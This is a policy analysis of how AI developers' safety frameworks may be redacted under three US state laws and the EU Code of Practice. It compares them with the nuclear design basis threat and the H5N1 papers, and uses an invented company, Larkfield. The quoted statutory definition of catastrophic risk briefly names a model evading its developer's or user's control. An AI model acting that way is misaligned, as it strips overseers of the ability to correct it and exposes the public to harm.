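*California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database of AI laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The EU rules come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up for companies to sign.

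| Element | Public in the three states | Public under the EU code | Sent to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Named in the laws | Named in the code | The same, plus other risks the developer identifies |
| Actor class | Not required | Not required | The attackers that the developer's security should stop |
| Severity level | Figures in the laws; how the developer defines its own thresholds | Summary of the developer's risk tiers | The tiers, with a justification |
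| Rationale | Summary of each risk assessment | High-level description of results | Detailed argument, and what would undermine it |
| Evaluation design | How the developer tests models against its thresholds | Not specified | Methods, scoring, elicitation and human baselines |
| Task specifics | Not required | Not required | Description of the tasks, with at least five random samples from each evaluation |

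California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds. A company might argue that it can comply by describing how it chooses a threshold, without stating the threshold. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subject, which gives officials there a better basis for objecting to a vague answer.

All three states also require a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. This rule helps outsiders notice when a developer moves a threshold. It also gives developers a reason to call a change a clarification, as Anthropic did with its novel-weapons threshold, because a clarification might not count as material.

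### The figures in the statutes

Legislators have published part of a threshold themselves. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

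- give "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. Publishing it gives an attacker practically no disclosure uplift, because the figures describe an outcome and not how to cause it. An attacker would gain nothing by planning to kill 49 people to stay under the threshold, since murder is a crime at any scale and the threshold only determines what developers have to assess and report. The phrase "expert-level assistance" suggests that expertise is an obstacle, but it covers four kinds of weapon and doesn't specify which expertise is needed.

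The figures are more useful to critics. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm starts, at the lowest numbers its wording allows, at 2,000 deaths or grave injuries and $200 billion in damage, which are 40 and 200 times the statutory figures. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might pose a catastrophic risk under all three state laws but fall short of OpenAI's definition. This gap isn't necessarily a violation, because the laws let developers choose their own thresholds. But readers can now ask OpenAI, and every other developer, how its framework handles harms that meet the legal definition but fall below its own threshold.

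The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model provides if people could get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion resembles the baseline in an uplift trial. If Larkfield printed the names of the three steps that defeat most amateurs, a model that repeated them would arguably pose no catastrophic risk under the definition, because the names would be public. Publishing too much could therefore weaken the law's coverage as well as help attackers.

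The EU code's glossary describes one kind of attacker quite precisely, although the code has no casualty figure. Samwald and colleagues define "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have substantial attack infrastructure, but no access to the target. Developers must protect their models from these attackers. A gang could plan to spend more than the published budget, but that figure doesn't reveal how any company's defences work, and developers also have to consider other attackers. The definition shows that regulators can publish a more detailed description of an actor class than most companies do.

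### Grounds, explanations and full copies

| Law | Grounds for removal | Explanation for readers | Who receives the full version | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with federal or state law | Character and justification of the redaction, as far as those concerns permit | Nobody automatically | 5 years |
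| New York | The same | The same | Nobody automatically | 5 years |
| Illinois | The same | The same | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | 5 years |
| EU code | Protecting safety and security measures, or sensitive commercial information | None required | The AI Office | At least 10 years after release, for detailed evaluation records |

The state laws allow redactions only on the grounds they list, whereas Anthropic's voluntary list of grounds is open-ended. A redaction must also be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, so a loose connection to public safety should not be enough. But the developer is the first to judge what is necessary, and, unlike the Seoul promise, none of the laws requires it to weigh a trade secret against the public benefit of disclosure.

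New York nearly had a stronger rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, and required an annual independent audit. The transparency and reporting requirements that replaced it in March 2026 include neither duty. The state's financial regulator has broad rulemaking power under the new law, so it might be able to ask for more.

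Five years may be too short a time to keep redacted information. If a model stays in use for seven years, its developer could destroy that information two years before withdrawing the model. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report until five years after the model's withdrawal, which would be year twelve. An investigator might then have the auditor's conclusions without the redacted passages that supported them. Under the EU's ten-year rule, the developer would have to keep the evaluation records until at least year ten.

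### One paragraph under four sets of rules

Larkfield's full framework contains this invented paragraph:

> Only vetted users may access a model that would let five science graduates kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Amateurs usually fail at steps A, B and C. We use our own training recipe, R, to bring out a model's full ability. Our test tasks come from Northgate, whose contract forbids us to name it publicly. We planned to test 200 volunteers but tested 20 to meet the release date.

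| Passage | California, New York and Illinois | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about five graduates and 1,000 deaths | No ground for removing it | Should appear, perhaps in shorter form |
| Steps A, B and C | Removable for public safety | Removable if publication would weaken safeguards; a summary need not include them anyway |
| Training recipe R | Removable as a trade secret | Removable as commercial information |
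| Northgate's name | Doubtful, since a contract is not a law, though the name might be a trade secret | Probably removable as commercial information |
| 20 volunteers instead of 200 | No ground for removing it | No ground for removing it, but a summary could leave it out |

If Larkfield followed the state rules carefully and Northgate's name was not a trade secret, the public would read:

> Only vetted users may access a model that would let five science graduates kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Amateurs usually fail at (redacted: names of three steps; public safety). We bring out a model's full ability with our own training recipe, (redacted: technical method; trade secret). Our test tasks come from Northgate. We planned to test 200 volunteers but tested only 20, to meet the release date.

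A biologist could object that the trial is too small without learning anything dangerous. With ten people in each group, a single volunteer could change the result, since two successes against one would count as a doubling and put the model over Larkfield's threshold, while one against one would keep it under.

The EU version might read: "Larkfield restricts access to models with dangerous biological capabilities, which it assesses in trials with volunteers." Readers couldn't tell from that sentence that Larkfield had left anything out. The code also requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, so Larkfield might argue that it doesn't have to publish one.

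A less candid company could also explain its redactions much less clearly under the state rules, which don't specify how detailed the description must be. It could merge the hidden passages into one block and label it "sensitive technical information; public safety and trade secrets". Readers could not then tell which words were hazardous and which were only commercially valuable.

Larkfield could also leave the sentence about the volunteers out of its framework from the start. The states require only summaries of assessments and their results, and an omission is not a redaction, so the company would not have to explain it to readers. This is the easiest way to hide weak evidence, and the redaction rules can't prevent it. The main protection is that all three laws separately ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Larkfield might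 break that rule if it claimed to have run a "full-scale trial" after testing 20 people, but probably not if it wrote only that it had run a trial. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Telling a hazard from an embarrassment

There is a good case for broad grounds, because legislators can't predict every detail that might help an attacker, and a narrow list could force a company to publish something dangerous that nobody had thought of. Companies also have obligations to their suppliers. In a post for the American University Business Law Review, Martinez argues that SB 53 puts trade secrets at risk and could expose developers to claims under confidentiality agreements, since they often license other firms' proprietary information to build and test their models. Martinez also points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, not what a developer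 sends the state in confidence.

California has partly addressed that concern. Developers send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. Such protections are better than letting companies redact what officials see, because the officials' job is to notice what the public can't.

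The objection to broad grounds for redaction is that the company with the most to lose from disclosure decides which ground applies. It could cite public safety to protect a trade secret or to hide work it didn't finish. Under the New York and Illinois laws, members of the public can complain about a suspicious redaction, but only the attorney general can sue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

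The EU code gives a regulator the best way to tell whether the parts missing from a public summary are dangerous, commercially valuable or just unflattering. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval, and normally the full model report by the time the model is released, so it can compare both with the summary.

The random samples are especially useful because the company can't choose the most impressive ones. Five are enough to expose a test that is bad throughout, but they can easily miss scattered errors. If 10% of the questions were faulty, the chance that five random samples would include none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 samples, it falls to about 4%. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and it should do so for any test that decides a verdict.

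A developer may redact its model report to the EU's AI Office if national security laws require it. An American company might therefore have to withhold the most hazardous material about weapons, and the Office would need help from a US agency to check that part of the argument.

The public learns little from the AI Office's access, because the code doesn't require the office to publish its view of what companies removed. The public may learn more from outside evaluators. The code requires companies to give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe. A company may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability that Larkfield's 20 volunteers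 had missed could publish the finding within weeks.

The duty to describe and justify each redaction helps outsiders, but they still can't check whether the developer's justification is true. Illinois comes closest to fixing this. Its auditor can see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor could report an unnecessary redaction as a violation.

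But the developer chooses the auditor, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge each redaction. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, but not necessarily in biology. The developer also redacts the audit report before publishing it and sending it to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the Act grants them access only "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some.

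Illinois could make its audit much more useful without giving anyone new access. For each redaction, the auditor would publish whether the stated ground applies and whether the hidden text affects the developer's conclusion. In Larkfield's case, the auditor could confirm that steps A, B and C are hazardous and that recipe R is a trade secret. The auditor should also list any important evidence that the public documents leave out, since a company would hide the missing 180 volunteers that way. State officials should receive the full audit report so that a developer can't redact the auditor's criticism of its redactions.

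### If Congress passes a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed several frontier AI bills, but none had passed by early December 2026. If one passes, its redaction clause will matter more in Illinois than in the other two states, because the states differ in how they let developers substitute federal rules for state rules.

In California and New York, a developer can follow an approved federal law to satisfy only the state's rules on reporting safety incidents. The developer would still have to explain its redactions, unless Congress overrode the state laws. In Illinois, a developer can comply with the whole Act through an approved federal law, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standards.

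To qualify in Illinois, the federal law must have equivalent or stricter rules on incident reporting and independent audits, and aim to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. No condition mentions publication or redaction. A federal law with strong audits but no duty to explain redactions might therefore qualify, and a developer could argue that it no longer had to tell Illinois readers what it had removed or why. Congress could prevent this by writing the states' duty to explain redactions into its own bill and giving the regulator the full text, as the EU does.

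## Two older cases: nuclear plant security and the H5N1 papers

The US government already publishes only part of its security threshold for nuclear power plants, while letting certain overseers read all of it. Each plant must be able to repel an attack of a given strength. The public can read what kind of attackers the government has in mind, but not how many. In 2011 the government also tried to keep the methods out of two scientific papers on bird flu. It had no way to pass those methods to the researchers who needed them, and the journals published both papers the following year.

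### The attack a plant must be able to repel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses US nuclear plants, calls this attack the "design basis threat". It issued the first version in 1977 and made it more demanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001, through a non-public order in April 2003. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued because the agency had changed the rule without the proper public procedure. According to the group, the case became moot when the agency agreed to follow that procedure. In 2005 Congress also ordered the agency to revise the threat through a public rulemaking.

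The outcome was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule that describes the attackers in general terms. The specifics are in restricted documents, which the agency shows only to people with clearance who need the information. The public text was essentially the same in July 2026, as shown in *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

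| Element | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Sabotage that could release radioactivity, and theft of weapons-usable material; attacks by land, water, computer or insiders, but not from the air | Little or nothing |
| Actor class | Dedicated attackers with military training, willing to die, possibly with inside help | Number of attackers, exact weapons, size of vehicle bombs |
| Severity level | The outcomes to prevent, without a casualty figure | Little or nothing |
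| Rationale | The threat is the largest that private guards can reasonably be expected to repel; a statistical study of past attacks helped to set the number of attackers | The intelligence behind it |
| Evaluation design | Mock attacks on each plant at least every three years, which the agency designs and judges | The numbers and weapons that limit the mock attackers |
| Task specifics | None | Attack scenarios and detailed results |

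The agency has a good reason to withhold the number of attackers, because a real group could then bring more people than the guards had prepared for. If a group thought every number from 1 to 32 equally likely, publishing the true one would convey log₂ 32, or 5 bits. That is much less than the 13.3 bits in Larkfield's list of bottlenecks, but the group could use it immediately.

The public text was still detailed enough for outsiders to find faults in it. An early draft described attackers able to operate as "one or more teams", and several commenters pointed out that a plant might claim to comply by preparing for only one team. The agency did not accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it replaced the phrase with four ways the attackers might divide up and required plants to prepare for all four. It also added cyberattacks, partly in response to a comment.

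Other changes made the public text less informative. The old rule mentioned "several persons" with weapons "up to and including" a certain type. The new rule drops the first phrase and shortens the second to "including", which the agency said would give it more flexibility. The rule now gives only an example of the weapons instead of an upper limit, so the agency can add a heavier weapon to the restricted documents, and later remove it, without changing the public text.

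Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The agency replied that the restricted documents are only guidance, and that the public rule contains everything the plants must legally do. But the mock attackers use the numbers and weapons given in the restricted documents, so a plant that ignored those documents could easily fail its inspection.

Commenters also complained that the agency had shown drafts of the restricted documents to the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, but not to the public. New Jersey and Illinois had also seen the drafts. The agency answered that all three had clearance and a need to know, and that it had considered no private comments on the 2007 rule. In 2003, however, the institute had commented on the secret details, and some of those details later changed.

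### What the auditors found

The public knows about those changes because the chairman of a House subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the agency had set the 2003 threat. GAO's auditors read the secret documents and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had been in office. They wrote a classified report and a public one, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

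The agency's threat analysts had started from intelligence about what terrorists had done around the world. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments, and kept analysing intelligence while the comments arrived. The institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. They kept the insider and one weapon the institute had opposed. The commissioners, who had the final vote, removed that weapon and one other.

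The industry had a lot of money at stake. The institute estimated that defending against one of the weapons would have cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially, plus up to $2 million a year. For all 65 sites, the initial cost would have been $65 million to $455 million.

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" and found that the number of attackers matched the analysts' recommendation. It did not find that the industry had dictated the other changes. Officials attributed them to further analysis, and the analysts had noted that terrorists rarely used the weapons that were removed. But the same people had studied the intelligence while hearing the industry's objections, so outsiders could not tell which had persuaded them. GAO concluded that this created the appearance of industry influence. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National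 Security*, given on behalf of a watchdog group, says the audit detailed "inappropriate influence", a stronger claim than GAO's evidence supports.

The commissioners' own changes were harder to explain. The analysts had strong evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed, and the commissioners gave no reason for removing them in the document recording their decision. One commissioner thought they were weapons of an enemy state, and plants do not have to defend against enemy states. Another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably cope with them. GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what is reasonable, and that someone other than the threat analysts collect the industry's comments.

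According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, the agency later had other branches collect comments, but it resisted the criteria. Officials told the auditors that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and the 2007 rule calls such criteria "unduly restrictive". Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer specifying its tests in advance. Without criteria or tests set in advance, outsiders find it harder to tell a considered judgement from a concession.

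GAO's public report shows how much an auditor can reveal about a secret threshold. Readers learned that the agency had reduced the size of the bomb, that the industry had asked for the same reduction, and what some of the alternatives would have cost. The report left out the bomb's actual size and the names of the weapons. An auditor could do the same for an AI company. Larkfield's biologists could record the threshold they recommend before anyone estimates what it would cost the business. A reviewer could then report whether the final version was looser and who had asked for the change.

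### What the court decided

Public Citizen, the State of New York and a Californian community group asked a federal appeals court to overturn the 2007 rule because it left out attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 public comments had urged the agency to consider physical shields against aircraft. The agency replied that stopping an aircraft requires military weapons, so the task belongs to the government, and that plants had already taken steps to limit the damage from a crash.

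On 24 July 2009, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the agency in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. Two of the three judges held that the agency had not acted arbitrarily by excluding air attacks. All three agreed that it could rely on information it had not shown the public, because Congress had specifically allowed it to keep security details secret.

Judge Thomas dissented on air attacks. The agency had cited unpublished engineering studies, which it said confirmed that a crash was unlikely both to damage a reactor's core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Thomas pointed out that the studies in the public record, some of which the agency had commissioned, all warned that some nuclear facilities might not withstand an airliner crash. The agency had not explained the contradiction. It also had not offered the judges its unpublished studies to read in private, even with redactions,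 so they had to "accept on faith" that the studies supported its claim.

The majority found the agency's reasoning plausible and legally sufficient. It did not find that the secret studies were sound, and it could not have done so without reading them. The lawsuit was therefore a weaker check on the evidence than GAO's audit, although Public Citizen's earlier suit had helped bring about a public rule. The same problem would arise if a court let an AI company reassure the public with a test that the company kept secret.

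### Who could perform the five checks

For a plant, crossing the threshold means being able to repel the attack. The other checks apply much as they do to AI.

| Accountability check | What the public could do | What people with access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a plant meets the standard | Read a yearly summary for all plants, and learn whether a site's mock attacks had led to any findings | Inspectors and auditors could watch the mock attacks; GAO thought one site's performance "at best questionable" |
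| Notice whether someone moved the threshold | Compare the old and new public rules | GAO compared the secret drafts |
| Judge whether the tests measure the capability | Object that the company managing the mock attackers also supplied many plants' guards | GAO saw a lapse that might have told guards about a mock attack in advance |
| Contest the level | Call for more attackers or for air attacks, and sue | Commissioners could argue about the actual figures |
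| Compare standards | Very little | GAO compared the threat with the Energy Department's for similar facilities, and found it generally less demanding |

The public was best able to challenge the rule on whole categories of attack, such as air attacks, because the rule shows which categories it covers. It was harder to argue that plants should prepare for a larger attacking force. Several commenters argued that plants should be ready for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of September 2001. The agency disagreed and described how it had analysed past attacks, but the commenters could not tell how far its number was from theirs.

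Congress made some of the other checks possible. One of its subcommittees commissioned the audit, and Wells presented the findings there on the day GAO released it (*Nuclear Power*, 2006). Congress also required the agency to send it two reports on the mock attacks every year, one classified and one public. A single audit can't show whether the secret part of the threshold has changed since. The agency could state each year whether it had raised or lowered any requirement, without saying which one.

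### Two papers on bird flu

The bird flu dispute concerned information much closer to the task specifics of an AI test. In October 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had altered H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, how much the journals should publish.

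The board had faced a similar question in 2005, when it supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. This time it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutation data. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that the advice was not binding and that people involved called it a first. The board also wanted the authors to explain the possible benefits of the research and how they had protected laboratory workers and the public.

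According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so the conclusion alone was important. Learning that it could might encourage an attacker, but the board chose to publish the conclusion because governments needed the warning. It tried to withhold only the details that would let someone repeat the work.

### Nobody could deliver the methods

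The journals were willing to consider publishing the papers without the methods, but only if flu researchers and the people who monitor outbreaks could get the full details some other way. The government began looking for a secure way to share them. When the board met again in late March 2012, the government told members it still had not found one, according to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). Many of the obstacles were legal.

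The problem was harder because many people needed the details. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. If ten reviewers have access, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If 1,000 researchers around the world have access, the chance is about 63%. A government could lower each person's chance of leaking the details by vetting them, but vetting would take time and might exclude laboratories in the countries where the virus was spreading.

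Those countries had another reason to care. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned on 30 December 2011 that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic preparedness, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements*. Thirty-six leading flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research in January 2012 and later extended it.

In February the WHO held a meeting to establish the facts about the two studies and discuss who should have access to the results. The researchers presented unpublished data and clarified important points there, then revised their papers. The US government asked the board to review the new versions.

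### Why the board changed its advice

On 29 and 30 March the board questioned the authors, heard from public health officials and security experts, and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

The two sides disagreed first about the danger. The majority thought neither revised paper would let someone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority believed Fouchier's viruses might be both, and that his paper would therefore directly help an attacker. It was less worried about Kawaoka's paper, which involved less dangerous strains.

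They also disagreed about the benefits. After seeing new evidence from the field, the majority believed that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise worrying viruses and choose which vaccines to prepare. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so officials who concentrated on the laboratory mutations might overlook more important ones. It added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

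The majority also worried that if the papers were withheld, other countries might see the United States as hiding information that could protect them, and become less willing to share their own. The minority agreed that international cooperation was essential but doubted that publication would bring much benefit soon. Both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive results.

The papers and the evidence about risks and benefits had changed since the first recommendation, so calling it a mistake would be too simple. The board also had no workable compromise, because the journals would not leave out the methods unless researchers could get them elsewhere. If researchers had been able to do so, some of the twelve might still have preferred to restrict Fouchier's paper.

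Both papers came out. According to the blog emptywheel, *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and let people read it without a subscription. A third of the board's members still thought one of the papers was too dangerous to publish, so the vote did not support the blog's conclusion that the board's fears had been "entirely unfounded".

The board handled its disagreement well by publishing the votes and both sides' arguments, so readers who could not see the papers knew where the experts differed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) similarly shows that one of the five commissioners rejected part of the nuclear rule. A panel that reviews an AI company's hidden evidence could do the same. If it reported that it had split twelve to six over how easily someone could use the method, the public would learn much more than if it reported only that it found the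 risk acceptable.

In November 2012 the NSABB proposed four questions for deciding whether to restrict the publication of H5N1 research:

- Could the results cause substantial harm to populations of people or animals?
- Could the harm come soon?
- Are vaccines and other defences inadequate?
- Could someone misuse the information with little further knowledge, using skills and materials that are easy to get?

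A paper did not have to meet all four conditions, and the board acknowledged that the answers depend on judgement. Capable AI models could change the answer to the last question. A method that only a few specialists could follow in 2012 might be usable by more people once a model can explain the missing steps. Developers should therefore reconsider past decisions to redact or publish when models improve.

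### Where AI thresholds resemble the two cases

| | Nuclear threat | H5N1 papers | AI threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts with the secret part | The regulator | The researchers | The company |
| Who else needs it | Plants, inspectors and auditors | Flu researchers and health officials in many countries | Reviewers, regulators and sometimes other developers |
| What attackers could gain from a leak | Knowledge of the defences they would have to beat | A method they could use anywhere | From hazardous test details, a method or a missing step they could use anywhere |
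| Whether defenders could recover | Often, by strengthening the plants | With difficulty, since nobody can recall the method | With difficulty, for the same reason |

If someone publishes the position of a guard post, the plant can move the post, and other plants are unaffected. Publishing the secret number of attackers would affect more plants, because the agency applies the same threat to all comparable plants, but the agency could still raise the number. A published biological method becomes available in every country at once. The most hazardous parts of an AI threshold, such as Larkfield's three bottlenecks, are like the H5N1 methods in this respect.

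AI thresholds are more like the nuclear case than the H5N1 case in how many people need the secret part. The H5N1 details might have helped laboratories worldwide watch for a pandemic. Outsiders need Larkfield's bottlenecks mainly to check its reasoning, and a few qualified reviewers can do that. Other developers might use them to improve their own safeguards, which is one purpose of the Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks, but there are far fewer developers than flu laboratories. The failure to find a channel for sharing the H5N1 details in 2012 is therefore weak evidence that one for AI would be impractical.

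The legal position is less favourable for AI. The nuclear agency writes the threat description itself and gives it to the plants, so it always knows the secret part. An AI regulator knows only what the company sends it, which is a great deal under the EU code and much less under the three US state laws. AI companies also usually choose their own reviewers, whereas the nuclear agency did not choose its auditor.

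An AI company might cite the nuclear rule as a precedent for hiding the figures in its thresholds. The precedent fits only figures that describe a defence, such as the strongest attempt to steal a model that the company's security could stop. It doesn't fit the number of deaths that counts as severe, the size of the group that a model might help or the pass mark of a trial, because exceeding those figures wouldn't get an attacker past any defence.

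Because it started late, the board also had to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. Larkfield may face the same choice if it waits until a model has crossed the threshold. The board advised scientists to identify such problems early in their research, well before publication. For Larkfield, that means choosing a reviewer, arranging clearance and settling the legal terms before the first volunteer begins the trial.
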